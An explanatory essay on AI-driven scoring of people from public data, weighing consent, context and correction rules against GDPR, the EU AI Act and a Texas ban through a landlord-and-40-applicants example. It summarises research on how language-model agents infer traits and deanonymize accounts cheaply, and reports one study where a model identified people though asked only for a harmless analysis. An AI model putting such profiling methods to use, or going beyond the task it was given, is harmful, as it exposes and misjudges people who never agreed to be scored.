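# Whether consent-based limits on scoring people can hold when AI can profile anyone from public data

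## Scores, consent and the kinds of rule

A score is a number, rank or label that a system gives a person to guide how others treat them. Banks score people who ask for loans, employers score people who apply for jobs, and public agencies score people who claim benefits. Many laws limit scoring, and some of them require consent, so that an organisation may score a person only if that person has agreed. Consent rules are best suited to organisations that keep files on people and run systems built for scoring. General-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do many tasks and wasn't built for any particular one, lets anyone with a list of names produce similar scores from what those people have left in public view. The question is whether consent-based limits can hold when scoring no longer needs the person's cooperation.

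### The score and the profile behind it

A program or an official works out a person's score from a profile, the collection of facts and guesses about that person. In the United States, for example, a credit bureau's report is a profile that lists a borrower's loans, unpaid debts, late payments and bankruptcies. The credit score is a single number, usually between 300 and 850, that a formula computes from the report. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its guide *What is a credit score?*, defines the score as a prediction of how someone will handle credit. It also points out that nobody has just one score, since the number changes with the formula, the source of the data and the day.

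In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025), the legal scholar Genicot describes how a lender builds such a formula. The lender divides a database of past borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not, then looks for characteristics that distinguish the two groups, such as type of job, marital status and credit history. It weights each characteristic by how closely that characteristic tracks repayment. The lender then uses the same weights to score new applicants and lends to those who score above a threshold it sets.

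A job-match rating is often based on a less detailed profile. Software compares an applicant's CV with the job advertisement, perhaps adds a test result, and gives the applicant a percentage or a number of stars. The recruiter starts with the highest-rated applicants and may never get to those with the lowest ratings.

A fraud-risk flag is a score with only two values. A benefits agency runs its claimants' records through a program, which flags some claimants for officials to investigate. Genicot uses a case like this to show how hard it can be to say who made the decision. An official investigates the claimant, but only because the program flagged them.

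A person can object to individual lines in a profile, but with a bare score they can object only to the figure itself. In the rental market, landlords used to receive the raw reports and draw their own conclusions. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed about 400 landlords in California and found that almost two-thirds received reports containing an AI-generated score or recommendation, and that many relied on the score alone. The output is not always a number. According to *Tenant Application Screening*, a case study from RICS, the British surveyors' institution, most screening tools return a risk score, a traffic-light indicator or a note of specific concerns.

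### Forty applicants for one flat

Suppose a landlord has one flat to let and 40 applicants. The landlord gives their names and email addresses to an AI agent and asks it to rate each person's "reliability" from 1 to 10 based on their public posts. The agent is a general-purpose model that can search the web and carry out multi-step tasks by itself. It looks for accounts under each name, decides which ones belong to the applicant, reads them, and writes a paragraph on each person that ends with a score. The landlord rings the top five, and the other 35 hear only that the flat has gone.

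Some of this profiling dates back to at least 2016. *This Invasive App Wants to Sell Your Private Data to Landlords* (Hackett, 2016) described Tenant Assured, a British service that sent applicants a link, asked for access to their social media accounts and delivered an analysis to the landlord. A reporter who tried it got a breakdown of her personality, a list of every time she had tweeted the words "loan" and "pregnant", and the algorithm's confidence that she would pay her rent. *Mediating access* (Przhedetsky) recounts the spread since then of rental application platforms that gather social media activity and evaluate applicants by algorithm. TechEquity found a data firm, Tract, advertising AI that could read applicants' "public social records" for signs of undisclosed pets or smoking.

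Tenant Assured, however, needed access to private posts as well as public ones, so it had to ask applicants, which told them they were about to be scored. The landlord's agent reads only public material and asks nobody. A credit score gets whatever validity it has from records of who paid and who did not. The agent has no such records of past tenants, so its score is based only on the model's general impression of what reliable people sound like.

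### Consent, context and correction

A consent rule allows a practice only if the person concerned has agreed to it. For instance, a shop that relies on consent to share its customers' details with partner companies needs them to agree to the sharing as well as to its own newsletter. Under a consent rule, the landlord would have to write to all 40 applicants before the agent began, and rate only those who agreed.

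A context rule allows people to use data only for purposes related to the setting it came from, whether or not the person it describes agreed. A teacher's notes on a pupil's behaviour may go to next year's teacher but not to a mortgage lender. The theory behind this rule is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting, rather than as secrecy or control. *Say Something Else* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives the example of a detail that suits a close friend but may be risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a housing application. To judge a flow, one asks who is sharing what, with whom, for what purpose and on what terms.

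*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity a distant ideal, partly because somebody has to define the social norms of each setting. A rental applicant who posted party pictures meant them for friends, but the landlord may answer that noisy tenants are a landlord's business.

A correction rule allows scoring without consent but gives the person notice, access and a way to dispute errors. US credit reporting works roughly like this. The landlord could rate all 40 applicants, but would have to tell them, show them what the agent had found, and check again if it had confused two people.

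Laws called "bans on social scoring" mostly restrict the settings in which a score can be used. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or traits so that they are treated worse in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The EU's AI Act and the statute that the Texas Legislature (2025) passed both use the unrelated setting as a test, and a person's consent plays no part in that test. Genicot concludes that the same score can be lawful in one setting and forbidden in another. A bank may use a credit score to decide on a loan, while a European landlord or employer who used the same score to choose tenants or staff might fall under the ban. TechEquity therefore overstated the law when it wrote that the EU had made predictive scoring of renters illegal, since legality depends on where the data came from and what the landlord does with the result.

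### What counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains rules of all three kinds. It restricts the reuse of data for purposes that do not fit the original one, lets people see and correct the data an organisation holds on them, and makes consent one of six legal grounds for using personal data. An organisation without consent may have another ground, such as a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. An organisation that does rely on consent must meet a strict standard.

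Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person may withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) and restated them in a short guide, *Consent under GDPR* (2026). Each condition depends on people knowing who is scoring them, although the law makes this explicit for only one.

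Consent is free only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB doubts that employers can normally rely on consent from staff or job applicants, and it has the same doubt about other relationships in which one side holds the power. People can't judge how refusing would affect them unless they know who is asking and what that party controls. But an applicant who knows that the landlord has 39 others to choose from will expect to lose the flat by refusing, so even an open and polite request might not produce valid consent.

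Consent must also be specific to a purpose. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cable television company has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on their viewing habits. It needs new consent when it decides to let other firms use those habits to target advertising. People can agree to a purpose only if they know whose it is. Applicants who let a social network show their posts publicly did not thereby agree to a use that a landlord thought of years later.

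For consent to be informed, the GDPR requires that a person know at least the identity of the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Here, that is the scorer. The request must also state the purpose, the type of data, the right to withdraw and, where relevant, the use of automated decisions. If several controllers want to rely on the same consent, the request must name them all.

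In practice, people often do not know which company screens them. TechEquity asked more than 1,000 renters in California, where the GDPR does not apply to an ordinary local letting, to name the company that had screened their application. Only 3% named a screening firm, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. Some may have misread the question. But applicants there typically sign a consent to background checks, so many of the 76% had probably agreed to a check without being able to say who would carry it out.

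Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act, so silence, a pre-ticked box or scrolling down a page is not enough. Posting in public is also deliberate, but the poster is addressing an audience, not answering a landlord's request, so the post cannot count as agreement to a rating.

Finally, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and once someone withdraws, the organisation must stop the processing. The 35 rejected applicants know how to reach the landlord, but they have no reason to think there is any processing to stop.

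The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An organisation that relies on consent to justify such a decision must get explicit consent, for example through a signed statement or a completed online form. These rules still apply because the proposed amendments to the GDPR are not yet law. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data.

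### Three ways for a score to be wrong

A record error is a false fact in the data behind a score, such as an eviction that never happened or a debt listed as unpaid that the person paid years ago. Karpinski (2025), in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, writes that screening programs routinely return incorrect, outdated or misleading information. Record errors are the easiest to prove, because a receipt or court document can settle the matter. But proof does not guarantee a remedy. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Report Examines How Abuse and Bias in Tenant Screening Harm Renters* describes the industry's dispute process as ineffective.

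An inference error is a wrong conclusion about a person's present traits or identity, and the facts behind it may all be true. The agent finds photographs of a dog and concludes that the applicant keeps one, when the dog is her sister's. Or it mistakes the posts of another woman with the same name for the applicant's. No post is false, so there is no entry to delete. An inference error can also become a record error. If somebody saves the agent's guess about the dog in a file, the next program to read the file will treat the guess as a fact.

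A prediction error is a wrong forecast of what a person will do. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* describes how Mary Louis, an American renter, was denied a flat because of a low score from the company SafeRent Solutions. Her landlord of 17 years had recommended her, she had a housing voucher to help with the rent, and her cosigner had a high credit score. She and other plaintiffs alleged that the system failed to account for vouchers, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. Louis had good evidence that the forecast was wrong, but she could not have proved it outright because she never got the chance to pay rent on the flat. Scorers seldom discover such errors either, because applicants they wrongly turn away never build up the payment record that would reveal the mistake.

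### When a limit holds

A limit on scoring holds if the rule covers the conduct, somebody can notice a breach, somebody can make the scorer stop, and the person harmed can get a correction. A rule may do well on one count and fail completely on another.

Whether a rule covers a score depends on the rule's wording. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, including "reliability", the word the landlord used. This definition applies whether or not anyone built the tool for scoring. The Texas ban binds only government bodies, so it does not cover a private landlord, however crude the rating.

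A breach is hard to notice. Rejected applicants see only a refusal, and a landlord with 40 candidates has to refuse 39 anyway. The agent's notes are stored in the landlord's account with an AI company or on the landlord's own computer, where neither the applicants nor a regulator would normally look.

There must also be someone a court or regulator can order to stop. When a firm sells scores, a court can restrict its product. SafeRent argued that it should not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. The judge let the case go ahead, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the settlement barred SafeRent from including its score in certain reports. When a landlord uses an AI agent instead, there is no such firm. A regulator could pursue the landlord, who is one of a great many, or press the company that runs the model, which did not build it for choosing tenants. If the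 landlord uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, the developer cannot turn it off.

A correction has to affect the decision as well as the file. The applicant whose profile wrongly lists her sister's dog would need to learn of the rating, show that it was wrong and have her application reconsidered while the flat was still free. If her dispute takes a month, another tenant may have moved in before the dog is removed from her profile.

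## What AI can infer about people from public data

To score the 40 applicants, the landlord's agent has to find what each one has posted, work out what the posts reveal, and judge what kind of tenant that suggests. Researchers have tested the first two steps many times since 2023. Language models, the text-trained programs behind such agents, can usually tell a person's sex or home town from their writing, but they do worse on income. They have also become much better at identifying who wrote something. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell a reliable tenant from an unreliable one.

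### From posts to a profile

Suppose one of the applicants also posts under a made-up username on a forum about bad commutes. She writes three comments in one thread: "Hovercraft cancelled for wind again, so I was late for handover"; "I'd just finished Year 6 when the London Olympics started, and the timetable hasn't improved since"; and "At least the dog was pleased to see me." She gives no name, age, job or town.

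*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that uses four copies of a language model to profile a user from their posts. One plans, one fetches the posts in batches of ten, one looks for personal details, and one merges those details into the profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

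The model then looks for indirect clues. Britain has one regular passenger hovercraft route, between Southsea and Ryde on the Isle of Wight, so the commuter probably lives near one end of it. "Handover" suggests shift work, perhaps nursing. English children finish Year 6 at 10 or 11, so someone who finished it in the summer of 2012 was born between September 2000 and August 2001. People seldom notice that they are revealing such things. In an example from Du and colleagues, a man reveals something about his height by wondering whether he would fit into a small sports car.

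For each detail, AutoProfiler then records up to three ranked guesses, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence. For the commuter, it might rank Ryde above Southsea, and nurse above care worker and police officer. It would be confident about her age, and just as confident that the dog is hers, though it belongs to her sister. A careful human reader would probably make the same mistake.

These details don't reveal her name, but the agent already has a list of names. One belongs to a woman who, according to her professional page, left school on the Isle of Wight in 2019 and works as a nurse in Portsmouth. The agent compares the page with the forum profile and concludes that they describe the same person. It could be wrong here too, since other nurses her age take the same hovercraft.

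Finally, the agent writes its summary: "Shift worker in her mid-twenties, relies on unreliable transport, probably has an undisclosed dog. Reliability: 5." Someone who knew the applicant could check each of these claims except the reliability score.

Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and obtained about 86 details per person. More than half of the details concerned sensitive matters such as health or relationships, although fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed anything that identified them outright. On a set of Twitter accounts, the system took about 30 seconds and 59 cents per person. The researchers estimated that a human profiler would need about an hour and cost 50 times as much.

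### How often the guesses are right

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the problem with an experiment on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers asked nine language models to guess eight traits of each profile's author. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time and the right answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. The researchers estimated that the models did the work 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. In their best-known example, a commuter complains of getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

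However, the researchers labelled the profiles themselves without knowing the true answers, using search engines and the names of the forums, which the models were not given. So the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The researchers also counted only the labels they felt fairly sure about, which came to 1,066 out of a possible 4,160, so the figure leaves out about three-quarters of the traits.

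Du and colleagues had the same difficulty with their Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's conclusions and agreed with every one that had a confidence of 4 or 5. But they were reading the same posts as the model, so they would also have accepted the conclusion about the commuter's dog. For a firmer test, the team used comments that language models had written in the role of invented people with known traits. GPT-5 got between 79% and 98% right, depending on the trait. However, invented comments differ from what real people write, which weakens this test.

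The best evidence on error rates comes from advertisements. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used 435,314 Facebook ad impressions from 891 Australians who had installed a browser plug-in and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. They had a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, guess six traits from the ads alone, then compared each guess with the person's questionnaire answers. Ads on a person's screen are not public, but a browser extension such as a coupon finder can read them.

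The table shows how often the first guess was right in the tests by Staab and colleagues (Reddit), Du and colleagues (invented people) and Chen and colleagues (ads).

| Trait | Reddit comments, GPT-4 | Invented people's comments, GPT-5 | Facebook ads, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8% | 95.7% | 74.9% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 94.8% | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 92.5% | not tested |
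| Location | 86.2% | 89.7% | not tested |
| Age | 78.3% | 84.8% | 41.2% |
| Occupation (for ads, employment status) | 71.6% | 97.5% | 62.0% |
| Education | 67.8% | 83.5% | 44.9% |
| Income | 62.5% | 78.9% | 9.1% |
| Source of the right answer | human readers | the invented profile | the person's questionnaire |

The ad figures are lower partly because ads reveal less about a person than their own words do, so the gap does not show how much the other two tests overstate the models' accuracy. But income ranks last in every column, and it is probably what a landlord would most like to know. The model reading ads had 12 income brackets to choose from and did no better than always picking the most common bracket in the census. Its errors on age were milder. It chose the wrong one of seven brackets in almost six cases out of ten, but on average it was off by less than one bracket.

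Chen and colleagues had six human judges and several AI models infer users' gender, education and income from the ads in 100 browsing sessions. The judges got gender right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. They got education right 34% of the time, compared with 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither the judges nor the models did well on income.

### Linking an account to a person

Deanonymization, or working out who is behind an unnamed record or account, is older than language models. In 2008, two computer scientists showed that a few film ratings were enough to pick out a person's record in a dataset Netflix had published without names. Their method needed neat tables of ratings and a good deal of expert work.

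Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with language models. They gave a model 1,000 anonymous Netflix records and a few of one person's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked it to find that person's record. With eight ratings, the old method and the language models each found the right record at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 found it in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the old method. Claude 4.5 found it in 53%, so not every language model did better than the old method.

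In the same study, an agent with web access read 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. The researchers could confirm ten of its identifications from public evidence. They had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or hobbies, so ten out of 40 is not a typical rate. In 16 of 20 cases that the researchers constructed, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right named person, although the request was for a harmless analysis and did not mention identifying anyone. A landlord who asks only for a rating may therefore also receive an identification.

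Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, moved from old datasets to ordinary accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles, then asked an AI agent to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At those rates, a landlord could try to identify 40 applicants for at most $160. The agent would name about 27 correctly, confuse three with strangers and leave ten unidentified.

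The landlord's task runs in the other direction, from a known person to an unknown account. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, by searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they set the system to answer only if it was very sure, so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The researchers do not think that the models notice anything a skilled investigator would miss, but the models cost less than an investigator's time.

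These people were easier to find than most, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is making little effort to stay anonymous. They argue that the share of wrong matches should still be similar for other people, but that depends on how many of those people have an account to find. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had one. Suppose instead that only 100 out of 1,000 applicants use a certain forum. If an agent finds 45 of them and attaches a stranger's account to just 1% of the other 900, it makes nine false matches, so one match in six is wrong. A system can avoid this by proposing fewer matches, but it then misses more real accounts. When Lermen and colleagues modelled a case in which only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, they could keep 90% of the matches correct, but the system found only about 9% of the accounts that existed.

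In the most recent test, *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li first tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews about AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. They found verifiable matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. They could not tell how many they had missed, so they built a second test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a public page, and had a language model write a mock interview for each, based on real facts but without names. The five best of 15 set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people, and two of the five used open-weight models. Everyone in this second test had a public page to find, so the 3.4% is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary professional, although it comes from a smaller model and leaves out any match the researchers could not confirm.

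A user of such a system can tell fairly well which answers to trust. The six strongest set-ups were right on only 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed, but on 89% to 97% of those the models had marked as high-confidence. Someone in a hurry may ignore that marking, though. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model overlooked them, it named somebody else in 82% of cases. Wen and Li point out that this moves the harm onto an unrelated person. In the landlord's case, it would also put a stranger's posts into the applicant's profile.

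Matching people by how they talk is less reliable than matching the facts they mention. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked whether the same person was speaking. When the samples came from different episodes, the two best models had error rates of 25% to 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. A landlord's agent that linked accounts because they sounded alike would make many mistakes.

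### Traits and character

In all the experiments above, the model guessed at facts that were already true. A birth certificate can confirm that the commuter is 25, and a payslip can confirm that she is a nurse. No document can confirm a reliability score of 5 out of 10, because it is a forecast.

Personality lies somewhere in between, because psychologists at least have questionnaires for it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments to predict gender, age, country and the four Myers-Briggs traits, which sort people into types such as introvert and extrovert. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the classifiers beat always guessing the most common answer by 0.25 for gender and by 0.20 to 0.23 for the personality traits, so personality was only slightly harder to predict. The difficulty also varied by forum. Introverts were harder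 to identify on a forum for teenagers, with its jokes and short replies, than on one about politics.

This is weak support for scoring anyone's character, because the users had declared their own personality types and the researchers reported only the forums and traits that had looked promising in earlier rounds. Agarwalla and Sayer also cite work in which language models classified personality types about as well as psychologists. But even if a model and a psychologist agree that someone sounds introverted, a landlord can't tell from that whether the person will pay the rent.

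The same study also suggests that character scores might reflect gender and nationality, even if the explanations never mention them. If a simple classifier can detect these traits in someone's comments, a large language model probably can too. Agarwalla and Sayer did not test whether the traits affect the model's ratings, and a landlord who receives only a score and a plausible explanation could not tell whether they had.

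### Foreseeing and blocking an inference

Consent is supposed to be informed, so it matters whether people can tell what their writing reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults four short texts each. A language model could infer exactly one of eight traits from each text, and the participants had to say which traits they thought were at risk. On average, they spotted the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% identified the right trait in all four texts, and 14% did so in none. Two-thirds noticed when a text revealed a location, but only a fifth noticed when it revealed an occupation. The participants also knew there was something to find, unlike somebody posting about a bad commute.

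The participants then tried to rewrite each text so that the trait no longer showed, and succeeded 28% of the time. The success rate was 50% for ChatGPT and 24% or 12% for a privacy tool called Rescriber, depending on its setting. Most participants paraphrased, which worked least often, in 37% of the cases where they used it. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%, and making the text vaguer worked in 71%. One participant hid a master's degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another unsuccessfully tried cutting a word about careers while keeping "MBA".

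Software that masks names and places does not solve the problem, because ordinary phrases contain much of the information. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial masking tool, and GPT-4 still guessed the right location 55% of the time, down from 86% without masking. Wen and Li masked 143 mock interviews in which at least one AI set-up had already identified the person, and at least one model could still do so in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Even then, some models identified the inconsistencies, attributed them to transcript errors and named the right person.

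Having AI rewrite a text can hide more of what it reveals about the writer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model identifies the words that give a trait away and another rewrites them. On invented comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing traits from 71% to about 27%. Some traits were much easier to hide than others. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. Adding a string of text that makes a model refuse to answer brought accuracy below 5%. But finding the right string requires access to the model's inner workings, so this was possible only for open-weight models. A profiler could presumably also delete the string before running the model.

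All of these defences must be used before the text is public. The commuter can be vaguer about hovercraft from now on, but copies of her old comments may already be in somebody's archive or a model's training data. In the tests by Wen and Li, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. She also cannot rewrite what her friends post about her.

### What other people's data reveal

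Even if the commuter had refused every request for her data, a model would still associate hovercraft with Ryde and Year 6 with 11-year-olds, because it learned both from other people. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2014 that once enough people have disclosed a trait along with the behaviour that tends to go with it, an organisation can infer the trait in anyone who behaves the same way. A shop can infer that a customer is pregnant, even if she refuses to say, when enough other customers have disclosed their pregnancies and their shopping shows a pattern. Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the tyranny of the minority, because the few who disclose determine what others can learn about everyone else.

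General-purpose AI strengthens the argument. In 2014, an organisation that wanted to exploit such a pattern had to collect examples and train a program on them. The landlord can now use a model that somebody else has already trained on a large share of the world's public writing, and no applicant can withdraw from that training.

The ad study gives some idea of how much can be guessed about a person from other people's data alone. Among people in the labour force, guessing "employed full-time" for everyone, the most likely answer according to the census, was right 57% of the time. Adding two years of a person's ads raised this only to 62%, so keeping those ads private would have hidden very little about their employment. The ads revealed more about politics. Random guesses weighted by the national vote matched a person's party preference 20% of the time, while the model with the ads was right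 40% of the time. So refusing to share data protects people most where they differ from what the statistics would predict.

The main reply to Barocas and Nissenbaum is that a pattern is useful only when there is data about a person to apply it to, and that less data means more work and more mistakes. Lermen and colleagues measured this by splitting Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and trying to match them up again. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, their system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that their best models lost the most accuracy when they had only 50 words of a transcript. Du and colleagues say that AutoProfiler works less well on people who seldom post. These differences could determine whether someone such as a journalist's source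 can keep a secret.

Withholding data helps a rental applicant less, because she needs a fair score. A landlord who wants a score for all 40 applicants will get one even for those who post little or nothing, based on an old photograph, a namesake's account or the lack of posts. An applicant who withholds her data will still be scored, but less accurately.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites restrict how fast outsiders can collect posts, watch for automated copying and stop bulk downloads. These measures apply to everybody, so they don't require each person to foresee how their posts might be used. They would hinder a company that wanted to profile a whole forum, but a landlord looking up 40 people would probably never reach the limit.

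## The European and Texan bans on social scoring

The European Union's ban on social scoring forbids certain uses of a score, whether or not the person agreed to them. In principle, it therefore protects people who don't know they are being scored, as limits on bulk copying do. The ban has applied since February 2025, but no authority is known to have used it against anyone. Texas has a similar but narrower ban.

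### The conditions of the European ban

The EU bans social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over "a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to what the person did.

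*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them partly to help national regulators apply it.

The Commission reads most of the ban's terms broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include health, income, "reliability" and the type of car someone drives. The ban can apply even if the score is not the only reason for the treatment, as long as it plays "a sufficiently important role", and even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it. The person need not suffer any harm, since being singled out for an extra fraud check is enough. A reward can also count, because moving some people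 up a housing list moves others down.

The condition about time is the least clear. The wording could require repeated ratings of a person. The Commission takes it to mean that the data must span a period, so a single rating based on years of posts would qualify. A one-time rating with data from "a very specific individual context" probably would not, although the Commission wants regulators to consider all the circumstances so that nobody can use this condition to evade the ban.

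The Commission's example of an unrelated context is a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk partly from claimants' behaviour on social platforms. Its example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, for offences that include returning library books late and leaving rubbish out on the wrong day. Either kind of treatment is enough. A third example, which resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involves both.

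Consent does not lift the ban, so a claimant who signs a form allowing the welfare agency to read her posts is as protected as one who knew nothing about it. An exception for consent would in effect let the agency exempt itself, since few people who need a benefit would refuse to sign. The drawback is that people cannot waive the ban when being scored would help them. A newcomer with no credit history might want a lender to consider her years of volunteering instead, but the lender would have to worry about applicants who scored worse on the same basis.

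### Credit scores, car insurance and refugee camps

The AI Act does not ban lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. According to the European Commission, lenders may still score customers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances if the data are relevant and the lender complies with consumer law. An insurer that offers tariffs based on driving data may charge more when a device in a customer's car records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

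The same industries can also break the ban. The Commission's examples include a life insurer that obtains a customer's spending data from a bank and uses it to raise the premium or refuse cover, and a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone should get a housing loan.

The lawful examples differ from the banned ones mainly in whether the data have an apparent connection to the decision, and people can disagree about that. The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It suggests that the ban may apply to an authority that uses cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to judge who might abscond. Yet it would allow an authority that follows migration law to use data on how people behaved in a camp for decisions about their resettlement or employment, because it considers those data relevant. Many people would think that behaviour in a camp has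 no more to do with a job than tweets have to do with renting a home. If courts generally accepted the Commission's reasoning, they would treat few contexts as unrelated.

The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines. But once a regulator investigates, the companies bear the burden of proof. The provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, must each justify their part. They must explain how the system works, which data it uses and where the data came from, and show that the data relate to the context and that any worse treatment is proportionate. This helps people who have been scored, since they seldom have access to this information.

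Where a law specifies which data lenders may use, complying with it may also be enough to keep them outside the ban. Landlords can rely on such a law only if their country has one for lettings. A score that falls outside the ban can still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that using data in an unrelated context may also breach the GDPR's limits on reuse.

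### The landlord and the 40 applicants

If the landlord's flat is in Copenhagen, EU law applies, and the landlord is a deployer under the AI Act even if they let only one flat. The Act exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity", but the Commission regards any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, and the landlord collects rent every month.

The agent scores each applicant's reliability from 1 to 10, which is an evaluation of a personal characteristic. It finishes within the hour, but it reads posts that go back years, so under the Commission's interpretation it evaluates people over a period of time. The landlord then rings the five applicants with the highest scores and ignores the rest, who are treated unfavourably because of their scores. A landlord who read all 40 profiles and used the score only to break a tie could argue that it played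 too small a part in the decision.

Much then depends on whether the posts come from an unrelated context. The nurse in the previous section was complaining about a hovercraft to other commuters, which has nothing to do with renting a flat. The Commission's examples support this view. One is a government system that rates people partly on their online activity and makes it harder for those with low scores to rent a flat. The landlord's agent is far more limited, though, and the landlord could defend using some of the information. A photograph of a dog matters if the lease forbids pets, and a professional page may show that an applicant has a steady job.

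The agent read everything it could find and reduced it to one score. If the burden of proof were on the landlord, the landlord would have to show that only related data had gone into that score, so pointing to the dog would not be enough. The agent's written explanation could not prove this because it may be incomplete.

An applicant would find it harder to argue that the refusal was disproportionate. A landlord with one flat has to turn away 39 people whatever they have posted, so losing the flat is not really a punishment for anything. The applicant could argue instead that the treatment was unjustified, since nobody has shown that such scores predict how tenants behave. The landlord would reply that finding a reliable tenant is a legitimate aim.

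So the ban probably covers the landlord, mainly because of where the data came from. Consent from all 40 applicants would not change this. The landlord would do better to limit the agent to records of past rent payments. The ban would then not normally apply, with or without consent, although the landlord would still need a legal ground under the GDPR.

An applicant's cooperation can matter indirectly, because where the data were "originally generated or collected" is relevant under the Act. A bank statement she sends with her application was at least collected for the letting. The landlord could say the same of old posts she hands over, but she wrote them for other people, and a court might well treat that as decisive.

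### A date, a single post and a security service

Suppose a woman asks the same agent to rate how trustworthy a man is before their first date. The agent reads ten years of his posts and gives him 3 out of 10, and she cancels. This is an evaluation, just like the landlord's, but her use is personal, so the Act places no obligations on her. The man has no claim under the ban even if the agent confused him with somebody else.

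The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. It does not cover criminal activity, so a stalker could not rely on it, nor would it cover someone who regularly made money by rating local men for a website. It also exempts only the user, so a company that sold an app for rating dates would have to comply with the Act even if all its customers were private individuals. Some users are hard to classify, such as a tenant looking for a flatmate to share the rent, who gains financially every month but is also choosing someone to live with.

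The Copenhagen landlord might give the agent a single photograph of an applicant at a party and ask for a one-off score. The photograph comes from an unrelated context and could lose her the flat, but it shows one moment in her life, so the landlord could argue that the condition about time is not met. If that argument succeeds, a landlord who scores people on a single picture may escape a ban that would apply to one who reads ten years of posts, although the single picture is much worse evidence. The Commission's warning about circumvention gives a regulator some basis for objecting, particularly if the landlord scored one picture after another.

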